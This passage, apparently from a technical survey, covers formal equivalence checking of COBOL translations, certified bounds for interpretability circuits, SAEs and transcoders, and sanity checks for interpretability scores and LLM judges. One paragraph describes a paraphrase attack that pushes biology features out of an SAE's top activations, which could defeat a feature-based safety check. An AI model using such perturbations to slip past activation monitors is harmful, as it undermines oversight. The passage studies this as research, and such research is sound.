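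As with the Java comment, a good result supports the replacement network but not the words attached to it. If an explainer wrongly labels a feature "idioms", splicing in the replacement still raises the loss by the same amount.

The sampling problem is also worse for networks. Programmers can examine each wrong fee, but the loss is an average over the whole sample. If the replacement raises the loss by 2 on one text in 1,000, the average rises by only 0.002, and a sample of 500 texts will probably not include such a text. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) therefore looks for certified bounds on how far a model with an SAE in place can depart from the original.

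## Proving that a replacement matches the original

Equivalence checking covers every possible input, whereas running two programs side by side tests only the inputs that somebody tries. It translates both programs into logical formulas and uses a solver to look for a counterexample, an input on which their results differ. If the solver shows that none exists, the programs are equivalent, provided that the formulas describe them correctly.

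### The fee routine as a formula

Write b for the balance. The COBOL routine and feeA, the faulty Java translation, become

fee_COBOL = 12 if b mod 1000 < 500, otherwise 0
fee_A = 12 if b < 500, otherwise 0.

The solver looks for a whole number b such that

0 ≤ b ≤ 999,999  and  fee_COBOL ≠ fee_A.

The solver doesn't have to try the balances one by one. The fees can differ only if exactly one of two conditions holds: the balance is below 500, or its last three digits are below 500. Every balance that meets the first condition also meets the second, so the fees can differ only for balances of at least 500 whose last three digits are below 500. The solver could return any of the 499,500 such balances, such as 1,000, for which the COBOL charges 12 and feeA charges nothing.

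Suppose a programmer then changes the Java condition to `balance % 1000 < 500`, as in feeB. The two programs could now differ only if the same remainder were both below 500 and not below 500. The solver reports that no balance meets this condition, which proves that feeB charges the same fee as the COBOL on every balance.

A computer could also test all million balances. But if the fee depended on a nine-digit account number too, the computer would have to test 10¹⁵ combinations, while the formulas might grow by only a condition or two.

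The proof holds only for the range in the query. With b limited to 999, feeA would have passed too.

### Loops and undecidability

Froimovich and colleagues, who evaluate IBM's COBOL-to-Java translator, point out that program equivalence is undecidable, which means that no procedure can give the right answer for every pair of programs. To see why, take any program P and write a program Q that runs P without showing its output and then prints 1. If P eventually finishes, Q is equivalent to a program that just prints 1; otherwise, it is not. A perfect equivalence checker could therefore tell whether any program finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

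Many particular pairs of programs are still easy to check. The fee routine has no loops, so a short formula describes everything it does. A loop is harder because the number of passes may depend on the input. Some tools, such as the C checker CBMC, copy the body of the loop a fixed number of times. If a routine adds interest once a month and the tool makes 12 copies, the proof covers only loans of up to 12 months. Other proofs use a loop invariant, which relates the variables of the two programs after every pass, but a person or a model has to find one.

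In 2025, Froimovich and colleagues judged formal equivalence checking "impractical in our context". They wrote that existing tools worked only in specific cases and could not handle the differences between COBOL and Java. In their example, a COBOL paragraph writes a customer record through CICS, IBM's transaction system, and then checks a status field for errors, while the Java version catches an exception instead. A proof that the two match would need a formal description of CICS as well as of both languages.

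### IRONPROOF

*IRONPROOF* (Blain, 2026) describes a tool that translates COBOL into Python by fixed rules, then checks the translation by turning both programs into formulas for Z3, a solver from Microsoft Research. The tool can encode only arithmetic, MOVE, IF and EVALUATE statements (EVALUATE chooses among several branches). It does not encode loops, file operations, database queries, calls to other programs or GO TO, and generally leaves any result that depends on them unproved.

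One of Blain's examples is a tax calculation. The COBOL applies a rate of 24% to incomes up to and including 191,950, while a faulty Python version has `<` where the COBOL has `<=`. Tests with incomes of 30,000, 75,000 and 150,000 would pass. Z3 returns an income of 191,950, for which the COBOL calculates a tax of 46,068 and the Python calculates 61,424.

Blain ran the tool on 2,345 programs, most of them from the test suite of GnuCOBOL, the free compiler. The results depend heavily on who wrote the programs:

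| Outcome | All programs | Written by others | Written or generated by Blain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved equivalent | 606 | 153 | 453 |
| Some outputs unproved | 101 | 66 | 35 |
| Counterexample found | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool failed | 75 | 72 | 3 |
| Nothing the tool could encode | 1,563 | 1,554 | 9 |
| Total | 2,345 | 1,845 | 500 |

Excluding the last group, the tool proved 77.5% of all programs and 52.6% of those written by others. With that group included, it proved about 8% of the programs written by others.

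Most of the proofs also establish less than the word "proof" suggests, because they cover only one run of the program. Of the 606 proved programs, 540 take no input, so each can run in only one way, and running both versions once would settle the same question. Another 37 read input that the tool does not model, and each proof covers only one of many possible runs. Only 14 proofs, including the one for feeB, cover a range of values for an input that affects a proved result.

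### Errors in the encoding

A solver works on formulas, so a mistake in the formulas can produce a valid proof of a false claim. IRONPROOF represents every number with unlimited size and precision, so it would treat SHORT-BAL as equal to BALANCE. It would then certify the wrong translation, a Python version of feeA, and reject a translation that correctly kept only the last three digits.

Blain measured how often the proofs failed in practice. In August 2026, an earlier version of the tool had proved 113 programs by other authors, of which 49 could be compiled with GnuCOBOL and compared from start to finish. In 24 of the 49, at least one variable ended with a different value in COBOL than in Python, mainly because COBOL cuts numbers to fit their fields. The 49 were the simplest of the 113, so the rate might be higher for the rest. Blain has not repeated the comparison on the current version.

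The comparison also exposed errors on the Python side. The tool encodes the functions in a Python file in the order they appear, without checking which ones the file runs. For 13 of the 49 programs, the formulas agreed with GnuCOBOL but the Python files did not, because each called an empty function.

The two encodings also share a parser, the component that reads the COBOL. If it misreads a statement, the same error enters the formula and the translation, and the proof still succeeds. The check can at least detect errors that arise after parsing. In August, it refuted six of the tool's own translations, including one that increased a counter that should have stayed at zero. (None of the six is refuted now, because later versions of the tool reject these programs or leave them unproved.)

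A separate check for values that do not fit their fields would flag SHORT-BAL. It flagged at least one variable in 167 of the 754 programs it could analyse. Many of these flags may be harmless, since the check would flag a two-digit counter even if the file never held a hundred records. Blain considers an exact treatment of field sizes the most important improvement to the proofs. For the fee routine, this would mean adding "mod 1000" to one formula.

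In April 2026, Blain also used the solver to check translations by a language model, Claude Opus 4.7. The test included 94 programs by other authors, and IRONPROOF had proved its own translations of all 94 equivalent. The solver proved 40 of Claude's translations equivalent, found counterexamples for 30 and could not decide 24. Across the full test, the most common errors were wrong starting values and off-by-one counters. But the counterexamples come from formulas that ignore field sizes, so some of the 30 translations may have been right.

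The tool can model almost no business software. Blain tried it on Amazon's CardDemo and on GenApp, the IBM sample from which Froimovich and colleagues took their CICS example. It could not completely model any of the 75 programs. It could model only one of their 712 paragraphs, and that paragraph contained a single statement. The main obstacles were CICS, database queries, text fields and GO TO. IBM's 2025 judgement therefore still holds for this kind of code.

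### Showing the user what remains unproved

Tools can check larger programs if they test for a weaker form of equivalence. *Understanding Large-scale Codebase Refactoring through Semantic-aware Differencing* describes a comparison tool for a company that rewrites machine-generated COBOL as more readable COBOL. The company's customers wanted evidence that the new version behaved like the old one. The tool ignores most statements and compares only the order in which each program tests conditions and queries its database.

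The tool turns each version into a graph. It labels links that represent a condition or a database query, and leaves links that only pass control onward unlabelled. It then follows both graphs together from the top, skipping unlabelled links and checking that each labelled link has a counterpart with the same label in the other graph. If all paths match, the versions are trace equivalent. Tangled GO TO statements can therefore match a tidy loop if both test the same conditions in the same order.

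COBOL programmers can write the same condition in several ways. For example, `A >= 0` means the same as `NOT A < 0`, and they can omit repeated variable names. The tool therefore rewrites conditions in a standard form before comparing them, but it still failed to match `A = 0 OR B = 0` with `B = 0 OR A = 0`.

The researchers ran the tool on 3,014 files totaling about 8 million lines. It proved trace equivalence for 139 of them, or 4.6%. In a more tolerant mode, which can skip up to 20 links that have no match, 902 files matched to the end. A link may have no match where, for instance, the company removed a jump to an empty paragraph. The extra matches are not proofs, and the tool marks every skipped link as "unsure".

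The user sees the two graphs side by side, with matched parts in green, skipped parts in orange, mismatches in red and unexplored parts in grey. The researchers recommend the tool mainly for finding the places that need testing, which is useful even when the proof fails, whereas a solver that runs out of time doesn't show where to test.

Leaving out statements was reasonable for this project, because only 17 of the company's 140 rewriting rules affected statements directly. In general, though, it leaves much of a program's behavior unchecked. The graph of the fee routine contains the condition `SHORT-BAL < 500` and its opposite, but not the fee or the width of SHORT-BAL, so a new version that charged 13 or gave SHORT-BAL a fourth digit would be trace equivalent to the old one.

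### From programs to networks

Checking a small neural network resembles checking a program without loops. With ReLU as the nonlinear function, each neuron either passes its input on or outputs zero, so a network with n such neurons has at most 2ⁿ cases, each of which is simple arithmetic. An exact check is possible in principle, but the number of cases quickly becomes too large, so verifiers usually calculate bounds instead.

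A verifier may fail to prove a true claim because its bounds are too loose. Suppose that x lies between 0 and 1, and that a network and its replacement both compute ReLU(x). Each output lies between 0 and 1, so a verifier that bounds them separately can prove only that their difference lies between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. Better verifiers track how both outputs depend on x. They may still fail to prove a true claim, but they never certify a false one if the software is correct.

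Early proofs of this kind concerned how well a network performs a task. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues studied small transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers. Running such a model on every input proves its accuracy, but four numbers from 0 to 63 allow nearly 17 million inputs. A shorter proof has to use knowledge of the mechanism to cover many inputs at once. The researchers compared 102 ways of constructing a proof and found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model. More faithful accounts of the mechanism also gave tighter bounds on accuracy. The main obstacle was small, patternless errors that added up across the model's parts.

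### Circuits with guarantees

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove that a circuit stays close to its model throughout a range of inputs. They combine the circuit and the full model into one larger network that feeds both the same input. An existing verifier can then check whether the two outputs ever differ by more than a tolerance δ. This is the same query as for the two fee programs, except that it allows a small difference.

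Write f_G(z) for the model's output on input z, and f_C(z | α) for the circuit's output when every part outside the circuit has the fixed value α. The circuit is input-robust if

|f_C(z | α) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ  for every z in Z.

In the experiments, Z consists of all images that differ from one of three sample images by at most ε in every pixel, and α is zero. The experiments compare the model's and the circuit's scores for the correct class. If the model gives the correct digit a score of 7 and δ is 2, the circuit must give that digit a score between 5 and 9. This does not guarantee that the circuit picks the same digit, since another digit could score higher.

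The second guarantee concerns the values outside the circuit. Sampled faithfulness scores can change with the choice of replacement values, such as zeros or averages. Hadad and colleagues remove the choice by covering a whole range of values. They keep a sample image x fixed and require

|f_C(x | α) − f_G(x)| ≤ δ  for every α that the model produces on some input in Z.

To find a circuit, their program starts with the full model and tries to remove one part at a time. It keeps a removal only if the verifier certifies the smaller circuit. For comparison, another version checks only the sample images. The table shows averages for input robustness on four small vision models:

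| Task | Parts in the model | Parts in the sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that are robust | Parts in the certified circuit | Time to find a certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

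The paper counts 31 parts in the digit model, but the model's layers of 13, 11 and 10 neurons add up to 34. The certified circuits are all robust because the search accepts only robust ones, so it is more informative that they need only one to three additional parts. Most circuits that matched the model on the samples failed somewhere in a small region around those samples.

Replacement values gave similar results. Depending on the task, 33% to 63% of the circuits found with zeros or averages stayed within the tolerance for the whole range of values. Finding certified circuits took 3 to 90 minutes on average, compared with less than a second for uncertified ones.

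The guarantee covers only three images and their close surroundings, and widening that region can make the circuit too large to be useful as an explanation. For the digits, raising ε, the size of the region, from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the average certified circuit from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 34 neurons. For the taxiing model, raising ε from 0.005 to 0.01 left 7.9 of the 8 parts in the circuit, nearly the whole model.

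### Four kinds of minimal circuit

Smaller circuits are easier to explain, so Hadad and colleagues also ask what it means for a circuit to be as small as possible. They illustrate this with a network that has six parts and two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. The output combines all six parts with XOR (written ⊕), which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1:

v₁ = x₂,  v₂ = v₃ = x₁,  v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂,  v₆ = 0.

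v₂ and v₃ cancel because they are equal, as do v₄ and v₅, so the network's output is x₂. A circuit counts as correct here if it outputs x₂ on all four possible inputs.

| Kind of minimal circuit | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | The circuit contains at least one part whose removal breaks it | all six parts |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
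| Subset-minimal | Removing any part or group of parts breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No correct circuit has fewer parts | v₁ |

(For the first kind, the paper uses v₁ to v₅. But removing any one of those five breaks the circuit, so it is locally minimal too.)

The circuit v₁, v₂, v₃ shows why local minimality can mislead. Removing either v₂ or v₃ alone changes the output, but removing both leaves v₁, which gives the correct output by itself. A search that removes one part at a time would do even worse, because it would drop v₆ and then stop with five parts, although one is enough.

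The search stops early because adding a part can break a correct circuit. For example, v₁ is correct, but v₁ with v₂ is not. Hadad and colleagues prove that if adding parts never breaks a circuit, the same search always ends with a subset-minimal one. They also show that adding parts never breaks a circuit when it satisfies both guarantees at once, the range of replacement values is at least as wide as the range of inputs, and any mixture of activations from different inputs is itself a pattern the model can produce. The last condition is hard to meet because later neurons depend on earlier ones, so many mixtures will never occur.

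Under the same assumption, they can calculate a lower limit on the size of any correct circuit. They look for groups of parts where every correct circuit must include at least one part from each group. The limit is the smallest number of parts that includes at least one from every group found. Some of the circuits found for the digit model were exactly this size, which proves that no smaller correct circuit exists.

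A network can have more than one minimal circuit. Both v₁ and the pair v₂, v₄ are correct on every input, and neither contains an unnecessary part. The first explanation is that the network passes x₂ straight through, and the second is that it computes x₂ from x₁ and x₁ ⊕ x₂. A proof of equivalence does not remove this kind of ambiguity, which Méloux and colleagues also found in trained networks. Preferring the smaller circuit would settle the choice here, but it would not show that the network relies on v₁ more than on the other parts.

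### Bounds for replacement networks

Language models are far too large for these methods, but a verifier can handle one layer and its replacement. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) does this for SAEs and transcoders.

A good match on ordinary text may not be enough, because an attacker can alter a sentence in ways that change which features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are most active. One test compares the 20 most active features for a sentence with those for an altered version, and divides the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. Two lists that share 10 features score 10/30, or 0.33. For GPT-2's SAEs, attacks that replaced one word with a synonym reduced the average score across layers to 0.37, and attacks that rewrote the whole sentence reduced it to 0.13. The scores for Gemma 2 2B's SAEs fell less, to 0.78 and 0.54.

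One example is a question about how someone could "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment. Four of the eight most active features concern biology, and a safety check for such features might block the request. Ladner and Althoff replaced "someone" with "somebody" and searched the region around the two resulting activations for the worst point. At that point, all four biology features dropped out of the top eight. The point lies in a continuous region and may not correspond to any actual sentence, so the change is less alarming than it looks.

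Their guarantees cover such regions. Let 𝓗 be a region of activations at one layer that encloses those of the paraphrases. A replacement is δ-equivalent to the model on 𝓗 if, for every activation vector h in 𝓗,

‖h − SAE(h)‖_∞ ≤ δ  for an SAE, or
‖MLP(h) − TC(h)‖_∞ ≤ δ  for a transcoder.

Here MLP is the part of the layer that the transcoder TC replaces, and ‖·‖_∞ is the largest difference in any single entry. The smallest δ for which this holds is the worst-case error. Calculating it exactly usually takes too much computation, so Ladner and Althoff bound it from both sides. An attack searches 𝓗 for a vector with a large error, which gives a lower bound. The verifier proves that no vector in 𝓗 has an error above some value, which gives an upper bound. If an attack finds an error of 0.6 and the verifier rules out anything above 0.9, the worst-case error is between 0.6 and 0.9.

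For the SAE at layer 1 of GPT-2, the researchers certified a typical worst-case error below 1, about as much as the model's own activations can change under such attacks. The errors grew in later layers, where the researchers consider them too large for meaningful interpretation. Loose bounds from the verifier cannot fully explain this growth, because the lower bounds from the attacks grew as well. Transcoders did worse than SAEs, presumably because an SAE only has to copy its input.

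SAEs are normally trained on unaltered text, so their training doesn't penalize errors elsewhere in the region. Ladner and Althoff therefore trained one SAE further, at layer 6 of GPT-2, with a penalty on the error that the verifier calculates for the whole region. The certified upper bound fell by about 90%. The SAE also became sparser, averaging 13.9 active features per input, 81% fewer than before.

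The features themselves remained much less certain. A feature is sure to stay among the top 20 only if fewer than 20 others could reach its lowest possible activation. After the new training, this held for only 2 or 3 of the top 20. Even with 3, the guaranteed overlap between the two lists is 3 shared features out of 37 distinct ones, or 0.08. An auditor could therefore rely on very little of the list of active features throughout the region.

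Ladner and Althoff attribute this mainly to the model. GPT-2 itself changes its next-word prediction for 21% of the paraphrases that replace a single word, so an accurate copy of its activations should sometimes change too. This is reasonable, but it may not account for the whole result, because the model's prediction stays the same for the other 79%. The figure of 2 or 3 is also only the minimum the verifier could guarantee, so more features may survive.

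All these bounds apply to one layer at a time. Ladner and Althoff construct the region at each layer from sampled activations instead of calculating what the earlier layers could produce. To certify the whole model, they would have to show that every possible output of one layer lies inside the region certified for the next. Their regions are still too small for this, by a factor of about five at layer 6, so the proofs do not rule out that small errors in successive replacements add up to a large one. The proofs also do not show how much an error of a given size at one layer affects the model's final answer.

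### Proofs and labels

Like side-by-side runs, these proofs don't cover the words attached to a replacement, such as a code comment or the label of a circuit or feature. Ladner and Althoff add that a replacement can be faithful but incomplete, because it may lack a feature for something unsafe that the model represents.

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, warn that labels may not reflect what a part of a network does unless somebody checks them against the part's computation. Under the strict standard they propose, a description should contain enough detail to reconstruct the part's function to within a chosen tolerance. The description "a mathematical function" is true of every part of a network, but it fails this standard because nobody could reconstruct a part's function from it.

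The explanation "fires on 'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" comes closer to a replacement for the feature. Someone could turn it into a small program that outputs 10 in those cases and 0 otherwise, then measure how much its output differs from the real feature's. But the explanation doesn't include the value 10 or cover "stop" after "can't", so the programmer has to decide both.

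## Testing the checking methods on known answers

A high score can mean that an explanation is good or that the checking method is lenient. Chen showed that a rule can score well just by counting marked words, so leniency is a real possibility. On an ordinary network, nobody can tell which is the case, because nobody knows the right explanation of any feature. Researchers therefore test the methods on cases where they know what the result should be. They can plant a known answer in a system, damage a good explanation, or remove the thing being explained. The last two changes should lower the score.

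### Functions and networks built to order

FIND, a benchmark that Schwettmann and colleagues released in 2023, tests explainers on functions that the researchers wrote, so each one has a true description. Some functions work on numbers, some on strings, and some imitate neurons that respond to a concept. The explainer can't see the code, so it chooses inputs, reads the outputs and revises its description. Models of the time tended to get a function's overall behaviour right but miss local exceptions, just as an explainer might find the threshold at 500 in the fee routine but never try a balance above 999.

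Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind released the same year, compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer. Researchers therefore know the model's mechanism as well as its behaviour, including which part holds which variable. Miller and colleagues compared ablations on a tiny transformer compiled this way. Because they knew its program, they could attribute the disagreement between zero ablation and patching to the ablations themselves rather than to a mistake about the mechanism.

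Compiled weights look little like trained ones, though. Most are zero, and the variables don't share directions, so there is no superposition. A method that works on a compiled network could therefore fail on a trained one. InterpBench, by Gupta and colleagues (2024), tries to reduce this difference by training networks to follow a known algorithm. The training procedure performs interchange interventions and penalises the network whenever its output differs from the one the algorithm predicts or parts outside the intended circuit have any effect. Researchers can then count how many of the circuit's connections a search method misses and how many it wrongly adds.

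The weights are more realistic, but ordinary training doesn't require a network's mechanism to be so tidy. The planted circuit also may not be the only valid one. Méloux and colleagues found many perfect explanations of a single small network, and a benchmark that accepts only one would count the others as wrong.

### Planted features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, planted features instead of an algorithm. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made artificial activations by adding up about 20 of them at a time. Then they trained four types of SAE on these activations, setting the number of features and the sparsity to the true values.

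When all the planted features fired equally often, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, one of the three, learned a close match (a cosine similarity above 0.8) for 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth type, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features on every input, recovered 99.9% of them. In a more realistic version, where some features fired thousands of times as often as others, all four types explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

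In the second version, Korznikov and colleagues chose feature frequencies under which the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity. An SAE that finds only those features can still reproduce much of its input while missing the other 92%.

This toy problem is harder than the real one in at least one respect, because more features are active at once relative to the number of dimensions. It has 20 active in 100 dimensions, while the SAEs that the same researchers trained on Gemma-2-2B had between 80 and 320 active in 2,304. Real SAEs may therefore recover more than 9% of the features that exist, but nobody can calculate the figure for a language model. TopK's success with equal frequencies shows that the density of active features alone did not make recovery impossible.

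### Right labels and random ones

The output neurons of an image classifier come with known answers, because training assigns each of them a class, such as "coffee mug". Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, used this to test a way of scoring descriptions of vision neurons:

1. An image generator makes pictures from the description.
2. The network processes these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs.
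3. A program compares the neuron's activations on the two sets.

One of the two scores is the AUC, the probability that a generated picture activates the neuron more than a control photograph does. The other, the mean activation difference (MAD), compares the neuron's average activations on the two sets of images. Across four networks, the true class names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, while randomly chosen class names averaged between 0.44 and 0.49.

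CoSy can therefore distinguish a correct description from an unrelated one. But explainers rarely give unrelated descriptions. They are more likely to give one that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a neuron that responds to all cats, or too broad, such as "animal" for one that responds only to dogs.

### Removing and adding labels

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested scores on errors of this size. They first showed that the evaluations in 19 studies share one form. Each compares two lists with one entry per input. The first list records how strongly the neuron fired, and the second records whether the concept in the explanation is present. The evaluations differ in the formula that compares the lists and in the source of the second list, which could be human raters, a labelled dataset, a model or the prompts used to generate images.

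To imitate an explanation that is too specific, the researchers deleted a random half of the concept labels. To imitate one that is too general, they added labels to random inputs until the number of labels doubled. A formula passed if its score fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons in both tests. The researchers ran both tests on real neurons and on simulated ones that match a concept perfectly.

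Suppose that a feature fires on 10 texts out of 10,000, with the same strength each time, and that the explanation picks out exactly those 10. Every formula in the table then gives a score of 1. The second and third columns show the score if the explanation picks out only 5 of the 10, or all 10 and 10 others. The last two columns show how often the score fell in the experiments on real neurons.

| Formula | 5 of the 10 | The 10 and 10 others | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels |
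|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.50 | 1.00 | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.50 | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.9990 | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| AUC, explanation predicts firing | 0.75 | 0.9995 | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| AUC, firing predicts concept (CoSy) | 0.9997 | 0.75 | 52.8% | 99.99% |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Most of the failures happen because the features rarely fire. Ten wrong labels hardly change the accuracy when the feature doesn't fire on 9,990 texts. On features that fired on more than a tenth of inputs, every formula except recall passed the idealised test with extra labels, but SAE features are designed to fire rarely. Of the 18 formulas tested, only five clearly passed: F1, correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), and the overlap between the two sets divided by their union.

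Both of CoSy's scores failed the missing-labels test. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this partly to the use of generated images, because a control photograph that happens to contain the concept goes unlabelled. Two of FADE's measures, clarity and responsiveness, are based on the same probability as CoSy's AUC and presumably have the same weakness, though FADE also reports purity.

The failure of OpenAI's simulation score is more surprising, because that score is a correlation. It fails because of how the inputs are sampled. When half were the inputs that activated the neuron most strongly and half were random, extra labels lowered the correlation for only 60% of real neurons. Such a sample contains few inputs like "bus stop" that an overly broad explanation gets wrong. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is why Huang and colleagues found low F1 scores among explanations with excellent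 simulation scores.

Passing the first test requires only that a score move in the right direction, so a second test used neurons with known concepts, mostly in output layers. It scored every neuron with every candidate concept and measured how consistently the correct pairs ranked highest, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0. Correlation reached 0.88, but only 0.66 with the half-and-half sample. Precision had failed the test with missing labels but reached 0.80 here, close to F1's 0.81. A biased formula can still identify the correct concept when the wrong candidates are mostly unrelated concepts.

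### Graded COBOL for model judges

The same idea works for the model judges that grade summaries and translations of code. *Automated Validation of LLM-based Evaluators for Software Engineering Artifacts* (Fandina, Farchi and colleagues at IBM, 2025) tests judges on three versions of an output, made to be good, worse and bad. The alignment score is the share of the three pairs in which the better version gets a strictly higher grade. Grades of 7, 5 and 5 put two pairs in the right order, for a score of 0.67. A judge that always gives the same grade scores 0.

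The researchers degraded the outputs differently for each task:

| Task | Good version | Worse version | Bad version | Sets kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise COBOL | Summary by a large Llama model | Its first 70%, continued by a small model pushed towards unlikely words | The same, after the first 40% | 147 of 285 |
| Translate COBOL into Java | Translation by a 70-billion-parameter model | By a 3-billion-parameter model | By a 1-billion-parameter model | 174 of 241 |
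| Write COBOL from instructions | Code from a real application | Two errors added | Half of the names changed as well | 234 of 300 |

The researchers tested six models as judges, with two prompts each. The smallest model failed on all three tasks. DeepSeek Coder, which is specialized for code, did unexpectedly badly on summaries and translations, so a model's general reputation is a poor guide to how well it judges. The researchers then tested the three best judges of summaries on a subtler set, in which the bad versions kept more of the original text, and the judges' scores dropped. Two of the three improved after the researchers rewrote the prompts based on the mistakes. IBM says that the method raised alignment from below 0.7 to above 0.9 on some tasks, and that its teams use the chosen judges when deciding whether to release a model.

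The right answers in this benchmark are less certain than planted ones, because models helped to choose them. Large models gave each version two grades, for how well it matched the input and how well the input could be reconstructed from it. The researchers discarded any set in which the average grades put the versions in the wrong order. For summaries, the two grades came from Llama 3 405B and Mistral Medium, which were also tested as judges and both finished in the top three. The filter removed nearly half of the summary sets, possibly including the ones these models got wrong.

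Much of the damage is also visible without the program. In the paper's example, the middle summary drifts into general remarks about COBOL and becomes ungrammatical, so a judge could rank the three summaries by their prose alone. Giving the judge the wrong program, as Chen gives a scorer the wrong explanation, would show how much it relies on the code. An error such as "Accounts below 500 pay 12" is fluent, and a judge could get a high alignment score without ever catching one like it. Crupi and colleagues set a harder standard by comparing judges' verdicts with test results.

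### Random networks and random directions

If a score shows what a network has learned, it should be much lower for a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of similar size, trained SAEs on the resulting activations, and used the usual explainer and the token-marking test to explain and score 100 features from each SAE. In the largest model, the scores for the random and trained networks overlapped.

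The gap in scores between trained and random networks was larger for smaller models. An earlier study of one-layer transformers also found that the scores distinguished trained networks from random ones, and another found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because useful chess concepts need not be rare, whereas most words and topics are rare.

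As a further control, they kept the trained network but replaced every occurrence of every word in its input with new random noise. Scores fell almost to the level of guessing. Leaks of the kind Chen found are therefore unlikely to have caused the high scores, since the control's test items came from the same software.

A random network can score well because it still treats different words differently. The word "stop" enters it as the same vector every time, and the random layers largely preserve the difference between that vector and the one for "bus". An SAE can therefore find a direction for "stop". The explanation "fires on 'stop'" and its score are then both correct, but they don't show that training taught the network the concept. Heap and colleagues accept this reading and recommend treating the scores as useful but insufficient evidence.

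They also looked for a difference that the scores miss. If p_t is the share of a feature's activation that falls on token t, the entropy

H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

is 0 for a feature that fires on one word only, and 3 for a feature that spreads its activation evenly over eight. In trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In random networks it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. Entropy is only a rough sign of abstraction, though, because it was also high for the noise control, whose features have no meaning at all.

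Korznikov and colleagues left the network alone and randomised part of the SAE. In one version the directions that the features write were random and fixed, and in another the directions that they read. A third, "soft-frozen" version let the written directions move, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of their random starting points. The main comparison used activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B:

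| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding single features that track a known concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These SAEs were only partly random. The SAE with fixed written directions still learned when each feature should fire. The soft-frozen version could also learn part of each direction, since a cosine of 0.8 leaves 36% of a vector's squared length free to point elsewhere. Its good results may mean that small adjustments are enough to produce useful features. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that ordinary SAEs work similarly, because their directions also stay near their starting points while the loss falls.

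The experiment shows that trained SAEs could score almost the same on these four measures if their directions were largely arbitrary, but it does not show that their features are meaningless. The 0.03 gap in interpretability is no larger than a lead researchers have reported for one SAE over another. A researcher who reports such a lead could also train a partly random SAE for comparison, which took about 12 hours on one graphics processor in this study.

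### Human raters

People can supply a reference too, although their answers need checking as much as a model's. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to help evaluate descriptions of neurons in two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16. The workers saw a description with 15 images and selected the images that fitted it, without judging whether the description suited the neuron. A program then calculated the correlation between their selections and the neuron's activations. Correlation was one of the formulas that had passed the tests with missing and extra labels.

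Labelling all 50,000 images in the dataset would cost about $600 per description. A small random sample doesn't work well because most concepts are rare. The researchers therefore used SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, to estimate which images would affect the correlation most. They showed workers more of those images and corrected for the uneven sampling. This cut the number of images needed by a factor of about 13.

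The workers also made errors on roughly 23% of their decisions. If a concept appears in 100 of 10,000 images, a worker with that error rate would select 77 of the 100 and 2,277 of the other 9,900, so 97% of the selections would be wrong. The researchers combined three workers' answers with Bayes' rule instead of taking a majority vote. If 5% of images contain the concept, each "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.77/0.23, or about 3.3, and each "no" divides them by the same number. The probability that the concept is present is then 66% after three "yes" votes and only 15% after two "yes" votes and one "no", whereas a majority vote would treat it as certain in both cases.

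The full study covered 100 neurons from each network and five explanation methods, for a total of 1,000 descriptions. Three workers rated 180 images for each description at $0.004 per rating, which cost $2,160. Reaching the same accuracy with random sampling and majority votes would have cost about $90,000.

Agreement between workers was low. *Beyond Top Activations* reports a Fleiss's kappa of 0.27 for the ResNet descriptions and 0.19 for the ViT ones, where 0 means raters agree no more often than chance and 1 means they always agree. Some of the disagreement reflects careless work, but some descriptions, such as "Undetermined Selectivity", were impossible to apply.

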